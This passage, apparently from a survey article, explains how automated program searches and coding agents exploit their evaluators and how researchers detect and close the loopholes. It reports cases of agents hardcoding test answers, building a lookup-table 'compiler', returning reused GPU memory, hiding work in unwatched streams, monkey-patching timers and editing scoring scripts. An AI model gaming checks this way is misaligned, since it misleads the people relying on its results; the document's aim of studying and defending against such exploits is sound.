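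A weight above 5 is safe only against this violator. If $S$ has no upper limit, a program with $P = 4$ wins as soon as its $S$ exceeds $80 + 4w$, so no finite $w$ is safe. Even with a limit on $S$, a program with a tiny violation can win. For example, a program with $S = 100$ and $P = 0.01$ beats the honest program until $w$ reaches 2,000.

Penalties that grow with the square of the violation are especially weak against small violations. If breaking a rule by an amount $\varepsilon$ adds $k\varepsilon$ to the quality and incurs a penalty of $w\varepsilon^2$, the score is highest at $\varepsilon = k/(2w)$, which is never zero. Penalties on overlap area can behave this way in packing problems, because when a corner pokes into a neighbouring shape, the overlap area grows with the square of the depth.

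To guarantee that every violator scores below every honest program, the designer needs a highest possible quality $S_{\max}$ and a smallest possible violation $P_{\min}$. If $S$ is never negative, any penalty weight above $S_{\max}/P_{\min}$ is enough, because it makes every violator's score negative.

One of Georgiev and colleagues' scores has this property. The task was to choose as many numbers as possible from 1 to $N$ so that the product of any two, plus 1, is a multiple of a square larger than 1. The score was the fraction of numbers chosen minus the number of pairs that broke this rule. The fraction can't exceed 1 and each bad pair subtracts 1, so only a valid set can score above 0.

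Their score for the Olympiad tiling puzzle had a smaller safety margin. A valid tiling leaves exactly one square uncovered in each row and column, and the aim is to use as few tiles as possible. AlphaEvolve had to minimise the score, which was the number of tiles plus a penalty of 1 for each missing or extra uncovered square, counted once by rows and once by columns. Overlapping tiles made the penalty infinite.

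The simplest cheat is to cover the whole grid with a single tile. This breaks the rule in all $n$ rows and all $n$ columns, so it scores $2n + 1$. On a 36 × 36 grid that is 73, against 45 for the best valid tiling and 70 for the simplest valid one. With half the penalty, the cheat would have scored 37 and beaten both. It would also have beaten the best valid tiling on every other grid larger than 4 × 4 whose side length is a perfect square.

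If a search ignores penalties, Google Cloud advises increasing the penalty weight substantially. In the example with scores of 80 and 100, this works once the weight exceeds 5, but it gives no guarantee when the quality score is unbounded. If the behaviour persists, Google Cloud suggests telling the model in the problem description that solutions that violate the constraint are invalid whatever their score. This may lead the model to propose fewer such solutions, but it doesn't change their scores. Any that still appear will win and become parents, so the evaluator has to enforce the rule as well.

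### Missing requirements

Sometimes the formula omits a requirement, usually because it seemed too obvious to write down. One example is the load-balancing task in Cheng and colleagues' study. It involved a type of language model made of many sub-networks, called experts, that uses only a few of them for each piece of text. Popular experts get more work, so operators run copies of them on several processors. The evaluator measured balance as the average load per processor divided by the load on the busiest one, with 1 as the ideal.

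One program achieved high balance by giving zero weight to 97% of the experts. For example, four experts might receive 70, 10, 10 and 10 units of work, each on its own processor. The average load is 25 and the highest is 70, so the balance (average divided by highest) is 0.36. A program could then put a copy of the busiest expert on all four processors and drop the other three experts. If the evaluator counts only completed work, each processor handles 17.5 units and the balance rises to 1, even though 30 units of work are never done.

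The researchers fixed the problem by requiring at least one copy of every expert. In the same paper, they argue that systems research suits automated search because correctness is easy to verify, for example by checking that a load balancer schedules all its tasks. That check is easy, but they added it only after a program had exploited its absence.

Something similar happened on a task about sending data to several cloud regions as cheaply as possible. The search was supposed to improve only the function that chooses the routes. When the researchers let the model rewrite the whole file, its program left out some of the data and cut the cost by 90%. They recommend limiting which parts of the code the model can change. That would have prevented this exploit, but not the one with the experts, because the task there was to decide how many copies each expert gets.

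In mathematics, the scoring formula often fails to require that the answer be interesting. Georgiev and colleagues found that the search sometimes drifts towards stable, trivial solutions. When they looked for a counterexample to Sidorenko's conjecture, an inequality about networks, they knew that perfectly uniform networks satisfy it with equality and so come as close as possible to being counterexamples without being one. They therefore added a penalty for nearly uniform proposals.

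### What the repairs cost

Exact arithmetic removes the need for a tolerance. A program that stores numbers as ratios of whole numbers never rounds them, so two distances can't look equal unless they are. But exact arithmetic is slower. On a problem about how tightly a function and its frequency spectrum can both be concentrated, Georgiev and colleagues weighed the choice between a fast evaluator that used rounded arithmetic and could be exploited, and a slower, more reliable one that used fractions.

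A common compromise is to search with the fast evaluator and check the best result exactly. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026) does this in studying how fast the work of multiplying two matrices must grow with their size. Each candidate ran for about five hours on one graphics processor in rounded arithmetic. The researchers then converted the best solution to fractions and recomputed everything exactly. Logarithms can't be written as fractions, so they replaced each one with a nearby fraction, rounded in the direction that could only weaken their result.

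This protects the published result but not the search. It works when the winning solution is nearly right and needs only a small correction, as with the slightly overlapping circles. If the fast evaluator accepts clustered points, the search may use its whole budget refining clusters, and the exact check will then reject everything it found.

To check a condition over a whole range of inputs, researchers can use interval arithmetic, which computes with ranges instead of single numbers. If $x$ lies between 0.1 and 0.2, then $x^2$ must lie between 0.01 and 0.04, and this bound holds even between sample points. The bounds are loose at first, and splitting the range into smaller pieces tightens them but takes more computation. *AutoNumerics-Zero* (2023), an earlier project that evolved programs to approximate functions such as the exponential, scored candidates on a sample of inputs during the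 search. It then used interval arithmetic to prove error limits over all inputs, but only for its most important programs.

Researchers can also restrict the search to candidates that are easy to check exactly. When Georgiev and colleagues wanted arrangements of points and lines with as many points on lines as possible, they couldn't use rounded arithmetic to establish whether a point was exactly on a line. They therefore allowed only points with whole-number coordinates and lines with fractional slopes and intercepts. This restriction also excluded some arrangements that don't fit on such a grid.

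Worst-case scoring, as used for the sofa, also helps with the many evaluators that have to split a continuous problem into small pieces. Tao reports that letting AlphaEvolve choose the size of the pieces worked well, provided the score allowed conservatively for the error that splitting introduces. With such a score, a candidate that uses overly coarse pieces only lowers its own result.

Google Cloud recommends weaker remedies for rounding exploits, namely fixed random seeds and a check of the winners on held-out data. Fixed seeds stop a candidate from winning by luck, but a rounding exploit will give the same false score every time. Held-out data wouldn't expose the clustered points either, since they would pass a tolerance check on a polygon of any size.

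Hard constraints reject every invalid candidate outright, so evaluators don't have to choose a penalty weight. For a puzzle about fitting squares inside a larger square, Georgiev and colleagues gave any invalid arrangement a score of minus infinity, and AlphaEvolve matched the best known answers for seven of the sizes they tried. But every invalid candidate then gets the same score, so the search can't favor those that are nearly valid. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026), another AlphaEvolve study, reports that without a smooth score, searches tend either to stall or to exploit loopholes in the evaluator.

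Cheng and colleagues likewise advise giving invalid programs a low score instead of zero, because failed programs can contain good ideas. In one of their runs, a program timed out after 600 seconds. An automatic repair step turned it into a version that ran in 2.6 seconds and became the best program of the run.

This seems to leave a choice between a smooth penalty that a candidate can afford to pay and a hard rule that gives the search nothing to climb. But the two can be combined. If quality $S$ is never negative, the evaluator can return

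$$V = \begin{cases} S & \text{if the candidate breaks no rule,} \\ -P & \text{if it does.} \end{cases}$$

Programs that violate the rules score higher the less badly they break them, which guides the search toward valid programs. They never score above a valid program, whatever their quality. Because the formula ignores quality when scoring violators, the search may move toward the nearest valid program even when a better one is further away.

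For some problems, the score can consist entirely of the constraint violation. The kissing number problem asks how many equal spheres can touch a central one without overlapping. Georgiev and colleagues fixed the number of spheres in advance and had AlphaEvolve minimise the total overlap, so the score had no quality term that could offset the violation. Rounding kept the total from reaching exactly zero, but once it fell below about $10^{-20}$, a mathematical argument showed that an arrangement with no overlap existed nearby. In 11 dimensions, this raised the best known number from 592 to 593.

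## Overfitting to the tests used during the search

Even when a scoring formula has no loopholes, a search can test programs on only a limited number of cases. The winning program usually scores higher on those cases than it would on new ones. Statisticians call this overfitting, and it happens in two ways.

A program search can overfit to its tests through chance or adaptation. Scores are noisy, so a search that tries many programs tends to keep one with a lucky score. Programs can also adapt to the tests by incorporating features of the test cases. In both cases, the winning program does worse on new cases than it did on the tests used during the search.

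### Lucky winners

Suppose every candidate in a search is equally good, with a true score of 80. Each measured score is off by a random amount that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 points. (A test subset of 400 pass/fail cases gives about this much noise when the true pass rate is 80%.) If $m_n$ is the average value of the largest of $n$ draws from a standard bell curve, the winner's expected score is

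$$80 + 2m_n.$$

| Candidates tried | $m_n$ | Points by which the winner looks too good |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.1 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 5.0 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 6.5 |

After 1,000 candidates, the highest measured score is about 86.5, although every candidate has a true score of 80 and none exploits a flaw in the benchmark. With 100 test cases, the noise doubles to 4 points, and every figure in the last column doubles too.

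Real searches should do somewhat better than this. Candidates run on the same cases and share much of their code, so their errors tend to be correlated, and a thousand near-copies behave like a much smaller number of independent programs. Some candidates also score highest because they really are better.

When the noise comes from running times that vary between runs, timing the winner again on the same tests will show whether its score was lucky. This takes much less computation than averaging repeated runs for every candidate, which would require 42 runs each to reduce the noise from 6.5 points to 1.

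A program can score well because the test subset happens to contain cases that suit it. Rerunning it on the same subset gives the same score, so only new cases will reveal the luck. Child programs inherit this advantage along with the code, and selection favors those that fit the subset even better. Over enough generations, the programs adapt to the subset, perhaps without any of them containing an answer that a reader could point to.

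### Answers written into the code

In other cases the answers are visible. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues, 2026) describes a search on a real product, an app that checks people's recitation of the Quran from memory. Speech recognition turns each recording into a rough transcript. A program must then identify which verses the person recited, split the transcript by verse, and reject recordings that aren't recitation.

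The researchers asked two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, to write this program from scratch, three times each. An agent had up to 30 experiments or an hour to edit its solution, run the scoring script and keep any change that lowered the error score. An empty program scored 2.0.

All six runs arrived at much the same algorithm. Claude Code stopped after 12 or 13 experiments with an average error of 0.078. Codex was modestly ahead at that point, with errors between 0.026 and 0.044, but it continued and reached an average of 0.007. It achieved much of this further improvement by writing answers into its programs. One program contained a lookup that matched a single garbled transcript and returned the right verse.

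Verse identifiers in this dataset have six digits, so the researchers could count the hardcoded ones mechanically. The three Codex programs contained 39, 19 and 41, and the Claude Code programs contained none. The count may include legitimate constants as well as memorised answers, so it may be slightly too high for Codex.

The set-up made memorising easy. The script scored programs on the same recordings the agents were working on, and it printed the correct verse identifiers whenever a program failed. The instructions did not rule out special cases. Two of the Codex programs scored better than the answer key, which got 0.008 because two recordings had inconsistent labels.

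Three runs per agent on one task are not enough to show that Codex generally hardcodes answers or that Claude Code generally doesn't, and Askarbekuly and colleagues don't claim either.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) reports a more extreme example. The task was to write a C compiler, and a search procedure called AIDE decided which of Codex's programs to develop further. One early candidate was a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. For another candidate, Codex had run the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the outputs in a 2,900-line table. This candidate compiled nothing and just looked up its input in the table. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones.

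AIDE chose the table because it had the higher visible score. If the held-out pass rate is a fair estimate of true value, choosing the table over the real compiler raised $V$ by 44 points and lowered $U$ by 43.

### Re-scoring finished runs

Researchers can check any finished search for overfitting by running its programs on tests the search never used. Pelleriti and colleagues did this for the ten tasks in their collection of search traces that came from contests on AtCoder, a competitive programming site. AtCoder also has a private set of tests for each problem. For each run, they took the programs that had set successive records on the public tests, scored them on the private tests and measured the change in AtCoder rating points from start to finish.

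Pelleriti and colleagues report 30 combinations of run and problem. They count 9 in which the private score rose along with the public one, 9 in which it fell and 12 in which it did not move. Six of the falls were smaller than 70 points, but the other three were 489, 1,610 and 1,995. They write that two of the four search agents overfitted on at least 30% of their problems, though by their own counts three did.

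Across the collection, the choice of problem predicted overfitting better than the choice of agent did. On one problem, OpenEvolve's final program gained 1,606 private rating points while ShinkaEvolve's lost 1,610, although both had improved on the public tests. The order reversed on another problem, where ShinkaEvolve gained 30 points and the other three agents, including OpenEvolve, lost some.

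The rating changes don't show the cause either. A program would lose points on the private cases if it had adapted to the public ones, but also if it ran out of time on a few unusually large private cases.

*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* covers far more runs, with thousands of trajectories from three leading models in five agent configurations. The agents saw only a public set of tasks, and the researchers kept a second set, the "real" tasks, for evaluation. They counted a run as reward hacking when the public score improved and the real one did not. That happened in 73.8% of runs on KernelBench, where agents try to write faster programs for graphics processors, and in 46.8% on ALE-Bench, the source of the AtCoder problems above. The rate rose with longer searches, from 26.4% after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100.

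These figures don't separate gaming from plain overfitting. If every program in a search were equally good and none gamed the tests, their public and real scores would still vary because of noise. After 10 steps, there would be a 10/11 chance that at least one of the ten new programs had beaten the starting program's public score. The program with the highest public score would then have a lower real score than the starting program about half the time. By the study's measure, about 45% of such searches would show reward hacking after 10 steps, and about 50% after 100.

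So a rate near 50% could come from noise alone. Noise is a weaker explanation for the 73.8% on KernelBench and for a rate that more than doubles during the search. Adaptation to the public tasks could produce both, but users would not necessarily call it cheating. A program tuned to a few public inputs is counted the same way as one that skips the work.

The study also tested self-critique as a remedy, having the agent stop to review its own work either at random moments or after a large jump in the public score. On KernelBench this lowered the rate by about 17 to 19 percentage points in some cases. On ALE-Bench it didn't consistently lower the rate, and in some settings the rate went up. The results may differ because an agent can recognise a shortcut when it rereads its code, but can't tell from the code whether a score was due to luck.

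### What a gap contains

Zhao and colleagues built SpecBench around the difference between two pass rates:

$$\Delta = s_{\text{visible}} - s_{\text{held-out}}.$$

The benchmark has 30 programming tasks, ranging from a parser that needs about 1,500 lines of code to an operating system kernel that needs about 110,000. Each visible test checks one feature, and the held-out tests combine features as real users would. The specification also requires these combinations, and a reference program passes both sets of tests, so Zhao and colleagues treat any higher score on the visible tests than on the held-out tests as reward hacking.

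The researchers' own reading of the programs suggests that few were deliberate exploits like the compiler table. More often, an agent had built each feature separately, as a hurried human programmer might, without the shared parts that would let them work together. One database program passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones. It could join two tables and group rows, but it couldn't group rows by a column that came from a join.

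The held-out tests are also harder than the visible ones, which by itself produces a gap for any agent that handles single features well but combines them poorly. The 90th percentile of the gap rose by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the size of the reference program, as one would expect if the difficulty lay in fitting many parts together. $\Delta$ works well as a warning that a visible score is too high, but someone still has to read the code to find out why.

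### Do broader tests help?

Evidence is mixed on whether using a broader test subset reduces overfitting, although researchers often recommend it.

*Barbarians at the Gate* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses a scheduling problem called Can't Be Late. Cloud companies sell spare computers at large discounts but can take them back at any moment. A scheduling policy has to finish a job before its deadline as cheaply as possible by switching between these machines and full-price ones. The evaluator replays records of when the discounted machines were available. The paper reports that policies evolved on a single pattern of availability did worse on workloads outside the evaluation set.

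In the follow-up paper, Cheng and colleagues repeat this claim and compare two searches, one using all the training data and the other only 3% of it. They set aside 70% of the data for testing. The cost curves had similar shapes, and the evolved policy kept its place relative to two older ones. They don't quantify the harm done by the smaller set. The comparison therefore doesn't support the claim, although 3% of a varied dataset may still contain more than one pattern of availability.

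Cheng and colleagues also varied how much feedback the search received on this problem. When the feedback was only the total cost, the evolved policy cut costs by 7.7%. Details of the five worst scenarios raised the saving to 13.0%, but a full breakdown of every record lowered it to 10.2%. Cheng and colleagues attribute the drop to overfitting, but a difference of 2.8 points could easily be noise, because repeated runs of a single search agent had standard deviations of 0.5% to 5% of the cost in their main results on the same problem.

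Reported results can also overstate performance on new data if they include the data used in the search. In their main experiment on this problem, Cheng and colleagues gave the search 30% of the records and reported savings on the full set. If the full set includes those records, a policy that saved 10% on them and 5% on the rest would have a reported saving of 6.5%.

SpecBench tests the effect of broader coverage more directly. Zhao and colleagues added tests that combine features to the visible set and left the held-out set unchanged. The gap between visible and held-out scores shrank from 35 points to 9 on the database task, grew by 25 points on the C compiler, and barely moved on several other tasks. Extra tests seem to help when an agent can do the work but the original tests didn't require it, and to do little when the work is beyond the agent's ability.

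### A public test and a private verifier

The usual protection is to let the search use one set of tests and to report results on another. *Accelerate Bench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) is an example of this approach. In each of its 32 tasks, an agent has eight hours to make a working scientific program faster.

During those eight hours, the agent can call a public test any number of times. The test rebuilds the program, runs it on a few inputs, typically two, and reports whether the output is correct and how long the run took. The agent never sees the checking code. When time is up, a private verifier rebuilds the submitted files and runs them on its own inputs, typically four, which are often larger than the public ones or freshly randomised. In a task about airflow over a wing, for example, the verifier changes the airspeed and the angle at which the air meets the wing.

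Only the verifier's result counts. If the original program takes time $B$ and the new one takes time $T$, a correct program earns

$$\max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{T}{B}\right),$$

so doubling the speed earns 0.5. An incorrect program earns nothing.

This design protects against both kinds of overfitting. An agent may submit a program because of a lucky time on the public test, but the verifier times it again, so the lucky time doesn't carry over. A program adapted to small inputs gains less on large ones. The protection is incomplete because in most tasks the verifier's inputs include the public ones, so a program tuned to those can keep part of its gain.

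Liu and colleagues also tested the verifier. For two tasks, they prepared 14 program variants, eight of them with deliberate faults such as leaving out a required output. The verifier rejected all eight and accepted the other six. It also timed the unmodified programs from all 32 tasks, which should have shown no change, and measured speedups from 0.923 to 1.017.

The choice of private test cases matters greatly, as AlphaEvolve's tiling program shows. The program was scored only on grids whose side length is a perfect square. If the researchers had held out the 49 × 49 and 64 × 64 grids, a program that worked only for perfect squares would have passed and seemed to be a general method. A 50 × 50 grid could have exposed the limitation. Only ten of the numbers from 1 to 100 are perfect squares, so even a few sizes drawn at random would probably have been enough to reveal it.

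In a second round of the Quran study, Askarbekuly and colleagues used 151 recordings for the search, held out 107 for the final test, and told both agents about the split. They also stopped printing correct answers after failures and ran each attempt in a fresh folder without the test recordings or any files from other runs. This time the Codex programs contained no hardcoded verse identifiers. Since the researchers made all these changes together, the result doesn't show which of them mattered.

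The gap between search score and test score averaged 0.231 for Codex and 0.052 for Claude Code, but most of Codex's gap came from a single mistake. One Codex program accepted a recording that wasn't recitation as genuine, and because the test set had only two such recordings, this added 0.5 to the program's error. Without this penalty, Codex's average gap would be about 0.065.

Although Codex had overfitted slightly more, its programs had the lower error on the held-out recordings for the main task of finding and splitting verses, 0.085 against 0.121. The gap between a program's search score and its held-out score measures how far the search score overstates the program's quality. It can't be used to rank programs, and the held-out score is a better guide for that.

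### When the held-out set leaks

A held-out set becomes less valuable as the people or programs being tested get more information about it. Askarbekuly and colleagues chose the program for their app partly by comparing held-out scores, and they acknowledge that the chosen program's held-out score is therefore no longer an independent final test. The harm is probably small because they had only a few finished programs to choose from. It can be much greater when someone can query the held-out set repeatedly.

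*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) analyses this problem in machine-learning competitions where entrants submit predictions repeatedly and see their scores on a public leaderboard. If the hidden test has 1,000 yes/no questions and an entrant submits 1,000 files of random answers, the best file will score about 55% by luck.

The entrant can do better by keeping every file that scored above 50%, roughly 500 of them, and answering each question by majority vote. Each of these files is right slightly more often than wrong on the hidden test, and the vote combines these small advantages into a score of about 71%. The gain comes entirely from what the leaderboard scores revealed about the hidden answers, so the combined file would still score 50% on new questions.

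Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, gives away less. It announces a new score only when a submission beats the previous best by more than a fixed step. If $s_t$ is the score of submission $t$, $R_{t-1}$ is the best score announced so far and $\eta$ is the step, the leaderboard shows

$$R_t = \begin{cases} s_t \text{ rounded to the nearest multiple of } \eta & \text{if } s_t > R_{t-1} + \eta, \\ R_{t-1} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

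With a step of one percentage point, the 1,000 random files would produce only a handful of announcements, so the entrant would learn about a few lucky files instead of 500 and would have little to combine in the majority vote.

Blum and Hardt proved that, with a suitable step, the announced best score stays close to the true best however cleverly entrants use the replies. For $k$ submissions and $n$ hidden cases, the error is at most a constant times

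$$\left(\frac{\log(kn)}{n}\right)^{1/3}.$$

The expression depends on the number of submissions only through a logarithm, so a long competition weakens the guarantee only slightly. The number of cases matters far more. With 1,000 submissions and 1,000 cases, the expression is 0.24, or 24 percentage points, which is too loose to be useful. With a million cases, it falls to about 0.03. The guarantee would be useless for a verifier with four inputs.

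The Ladder is also an awkward fit for evolutionary search, which relies on the scores of programs below the best one to choose parents. It makes more sense to use it to protect a separate held-out set that researchers check occasionally, for instance to decide when to stop a run. Where test inputs can be generated automatically, it's simpler to generate new ones for every evaluation, as some Accelerate Bench tasks do, so that there is no fixed set to learn.

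### Errors that both sets share

Fresh cases can't expose a fault in the specification if the same specification produced them. Write the visible score as $U + B + e_v$ and the held-out score as $U + B + e_h$. Here $B$ is any error that comes from the specification itself, and $e_v$ and $e_h$ are the errors peculiar to each set of cases. Then

$$\Delta = (U + B + e_v) - (U + B + e_h) = e_v - e_h.$$

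The shared error $B$ cancels, so the gap can be zero no matter how large $B$ is. GenProg's empty list is one such case, and the load balancer that ignored most of the experts is probably another. Shared errors may partly explain why LLM judges detected reward hacking better than held-out tests did in the EvilGenie benchmark.

Even well-designed held-out tests are finite, so a small gap on SpecBench shows only that a program also handles the combinations of features those tests include. Zhao and colleagues caution that it doesn't prove the program correct.

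Hiding the tests also prevents agents from finding errors in them. In the Quran study, both agents independently noticed that one of their recordings was probably mislabeled, and they declined to fit their programs to the label. The researchers confirmed the error and corrected it. If the error had been in the held-out set, neither agent would have seen it, and a program that got that recording right would have lost points.

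## Interfering with the measurement

A candidate can also get a high score from the harness without doing the task. The FunSearch program that changed the correct answer in memory did this, and so did the GenProg repair that deleted the file of trusted answers. Many of the best-documented cases come from searches for faster graphics processor (GPU) code.

GPUs run small programs called kernels, each of which carries out an operation such as multiplying two matrices. The machine-learning library PyTorch comes with ready-made kernels, and the KernelBench benchmark tests whether language models can write faster ones. In each of its 250 tasks, the model gets some PyTorch code and has to write a kernel that produces the same results faster. The evaluator runs both on the same random inputs, checks that the outputs agree within a tolerance, and scores the kernel by its speedup over PyTorch. A kernel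 can therefore get an undeserved score by passing the output check without doing the required computation, or by causing the timer to record the wrong time.

### The AI CUDA Engineer

In February 2025, Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, an evolutionary search for kernels. Halfacree (2025) reported in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* that the company said its kernels ran 10 to 100 times as fast as PyTorch on common operations. The company's paper, *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025), put the median speedup across all of KernelBench at only 1.34, with a few operations at 50 or more.

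According to Halfacree, Sakana AI had already thrown out some early results because its search system reused answers from an earlier PyTorch run. A Twitter user, @main_horse, later tested some of the published kernels and found that the search was still exploiting the way the evaluator used memory. Some kernels had bypassed the correctness check.

A week before the announcement, METR's *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (2025) had described a similar case. METR, a nonprofit that tests the abilities of AI systems, had removed one kernel from its results because it was far too fast. It believed that the kernel had picked up the correct answer from reused memory, which can happen as follows:

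1. The evaluator runs the PyTorch code, which writes the correct answer into a block of GPU memory.
2. The evaluator finishes with that block, for instance because it has copied the answer elsewhere, and PyTorch marks the block as free. PyTorch doesn't erase the contents, since that would take time.
3. The candidate asks for a block of the same size to hold its own answer. It uses a command, `torch.empty`, that reserves memory without clearing it, and PyTorch hands over the block it has just freed.
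4. The candidate computes nothing and returns the block.
5. The evaluator compares the block with the correct answer and finds a perfect match.

The check runs as designed, but it compares PyTorch's answer with itself. The kernel also finishes almost instantly, so its speedup is enormous.

A bug that stops a kernel from writing any output would have the same effect without any model planning it, and the search would keep the kernel because it was so fast. *Racer* (2026), a study of bugs in GPU kernels, describes a kernel that depends on leftover memory in a different way. It adds partial sums to a memory cell without first setting the cell to zero, so the total is right only if the cell already contains zero. A harness that filled free memory with zeros would stop old answers from leaking, but it would also hide this bug. Filling that memory with junk values would expose both problems.

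Sakana AI changed its account of the problem within days. In a correction in the paper, it said that the exploit had worked in "a small percentage of cases". By 24 February, it had issued a statement that instead said "a number of cases" and added that the system could also exploit flaws in the benchmark's tasks. The company apologised, said it had made the harness more robust and promised to revise the paper.

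### The revised results and robust-kbench

Lange, Sun and colleagues published the revised work, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, in September 2025. They ran an updated search on 200 KernelBench tasks and measured an average speedup of 3.13, which fell to 1.49 when they left out the tasks they considered flawed.

The fall reflects more than cheating. The researchers excluded nearly 90 tasks, some because the correct outputs were close to zero or barely changed with the input, but most only because a language model judged the PyTorch code to be inefficient. In one excluded task, the kernel multiplies a matrix by a diagonal matrix, which is zero everywhere except along its diagonal. The PyTorch code does a full matrix multiplication, zeros included. A kernel that skipped the zeros ran 51 times as fast and, judging by its code, gives the right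 answer for any input. That speedup is real, but it comes mostly from the slowness of the PyTorch code. In February, Sakana AI had advertised a speedup of about 57 for the same operation, so at least one of its headline figures may have come more from a slow baseline than from the memory exploit.

Another excluded task includes a softmax, which rescales a list of numbers so that they add up to 1. Here each list contains only one number, so the softmax gives 1 whatever the input, and the later steps always turn that 1 into the same constant. The search found a kernel that writes this constant everywhere and runs 124 times as fast as PyTorch. Its source code still includes the slow earlier steps, but the output doesn't depend on them, so a compiler can drop them. The constant is the correct answer, so clean memory would make no difference to this kernel, and only a change to the task would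 help.

The researchers therefore built a new benchmark, robust-kbench, with twelve operations from realistic uses. A kernel's output has to match PyTorch's to within 0.00001 across several random seeds, input sizes and sets of starting weights. This catches kernels that work for only one configuration, but it doesn't guarantee that a kernel that passes is fast on others, since the search still timed each kernel on a single configuration. Two of the three kernels tested on unfamiliar input sizes lost some of their speed advantage.

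On the new benchmark, Lange and colleagues report speedups of up to 2.5 times for the forward pass, in which a model computes its output, though their appendix lists a few higher figures. Gains were smaller for the backward pass, which computes how to adjust the model during training. A 2.5-times speedup is far below 100 times, but it is still valuable for an operation that runs millions of times.

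### The patterns in KernelBench v0.1

KernelBench's maintainers also revised it. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* lists four common ways models had gamed the benchmark. The new version mostly repaired the tasks, so the most direct remedies for these exploits come from other benchmarks.

| Pattern | Why it scores well | Change that closes it |
|---|---|---|
| The program contains no CUDA code and calls a ready-made routine | The routine is correct and often fast | Scan the code for forbidden calls |
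| The program contains a CUDA kernel but never runs it | A scan of the code finds a kernel | Check during the run that the timed work comes from that kernel |
| The kernel does nothing and returns reused memory | The correct answer is still in the memory | Compute the correct answer in a separate process, or overwrite freed memory |
| The work runs where the timer doesn't look | The timer stops too early | Wait for all GPU work to finish, or forbid extra queues |

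Tam, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness*, used the remedy in the first row when they ran their own search agent on KernelBench. They scanned for prohibited code, protected the reference outputs against reuse and invalidated any kernel that broke the rules. *CANN Bench* (2026), a benchmark for Huawei's AI processors, takes the approach in the second row and checks that the measured work belongs to the candidate's kernel.

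The first two patterns break a rule of the benchmark without distorting the measurement. A program that calls an NVIDIA routine produces the right answer in the recorded time. It would satisfy someone who only wanted faster code, but its score doesn't measure whether the model can write kernels.

The timing pattern works because the main processor doesn't wait for the GPU. It puts work in a queue, called a stream, and moves on. A GPU can have several streams at once, and *RealisticTritonBench* (2026) shows how a program can put the real computation in a second stream and return immediately. A timer that waits only for the main stream records little more than the time needed to launch the work. By the time the evaluator checks the output, the second stream has finished and the answer is correct.

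Programmers also use extra streams to do several things at once, so using them isn't proof of cheating. METR removed 17 solutions that used streams simply because it couldn't time them reliably.

*SOL-ExecBench* (2026), a kernel benchmark from NVIDIA, describes a subtler way to interfere with the measurement. CUDA lets a program record a sequence of GPU operations and replay it later with little overhead. One candidate did the real computation during the recording pass, which filled the output with correct results, but ran it on a stream that wasn't being recorded. The recording was therefore empty, so the timed replays did nothing and left the correct output from the first pass in place.

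KernelBench v0.1 also fixed timing errors unrelated to cheating. Dozens of tasks finished in microseconds, so the time needed to start a kernel could far exceed the time it spent working. The maintainers enlarged the inputs so that each task in the two easier levels takes between 1 and 15 milliseconds. ReLU, an operation that replaces negative numbers with zero, went from 0.013 to 6.97 milliseconds.

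In some tasks, a network kept information from one call to the next, so its output depended on what the evaluator had run before. The new version passes that information as an explicit input. It also corrects tasks whose answer was always the same, offers a wider choice of random inputs and explains how to recognise reported speeds that the hardware could not reach. The maintainers warn that new exploits appear even after they patch the known ones.

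### Altered evaluators and leaked answers

On some benchmarks, the agent can edit the scoring code. In *RewardHackingAgents*, Atinafu and Cohen (2026) gave language-model agents a folder containing the training data, test data and scoring script for a machine-learning task. The three tasks were predicting credit risk, recognising objects in images and judging whether sentences are positive or negative.

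The study separates two kinds of interference. In evaluator tampering, the agent changes the code that computes or reports the score. In train/test leakage, the training program reads the test data or its labels (the correct answers), which lets the trained model score well by memorising them. To detect tampering, the harness checks whether the scoring script has changed and compares the reported score with one from a trusted copy. To detect leakage, it logs every file the training program opens.

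Atinafu and Cohen tested each combination of two protections. One computes the official score with a clean copy of the evaluator stored outside the folder. The other blocks access to test data during training. They first ran scripted attacks that tried both kinds of interference, with 120 runs per condition for each of two language models. They then ran ordinary agents, which they had asked only to improve the score, 240 times per condition and model. Both models gave the same rates:

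| Protection | Scripted tampering succeeded | Scripted leakage succeeded | Ordinary runs compromised |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Clean evaluator | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Test data blocked | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Both | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Each protection stopped one kind of attack and had no effect on the other, so a benchmark needs both. The zeros for tampering follow from the design, because an agent can edit the script in its folder but the harness ignores that copy when it computes the score.

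The 50% figure is harder to interpret. The study counts any change to the evaluation script as attempted tampering, even if the agent was only being clumsy. It also pools two types of ordinary agent in equal numbers, so a 50% rate for both language models could mean that one type always edited the script and the other never did. The models were small, with about 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, so the rate is weak evidence of how often current systems do this.

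All the compromised ordinary runs involved tampering. The harness logged no leakage attempts, though this doesn't quite rule them out, because the log can miss files that a program reads through a separate process.

The protections produced no false alarms in control runs where the agent changed nothing. With neither protection in place, the reported and trusted scores disagreed in 11 of 240 control runs, which the researchers classed as inconclusive. They required direct evidence, such as a changed script, before calling a run compromised.

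In the control runs, using both protections increased the median running time by about 2%. With ordinary agents, scoring with a clean evaluator increased it by 25% to 31%. Atinafu and Cohen attribute this increase to extra checks and to agents running the evaluation more often. With the same overhead, a program search with a fixed time limit could test about a fifth to a quarter fewer candidates. Blocking the test data alone added only a few per cent.

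### What isolation can remove

A clean evaluator protects the scoring code on disk, but a candidate may still be able to change that code in memory while it runs. In Python, one part of a program can replace another part's functions during a run, which programmers call monkey patching. Some candidates in *SOL-ExecBench* replaced the function that reports elapsed time with one that returned a tiny number.

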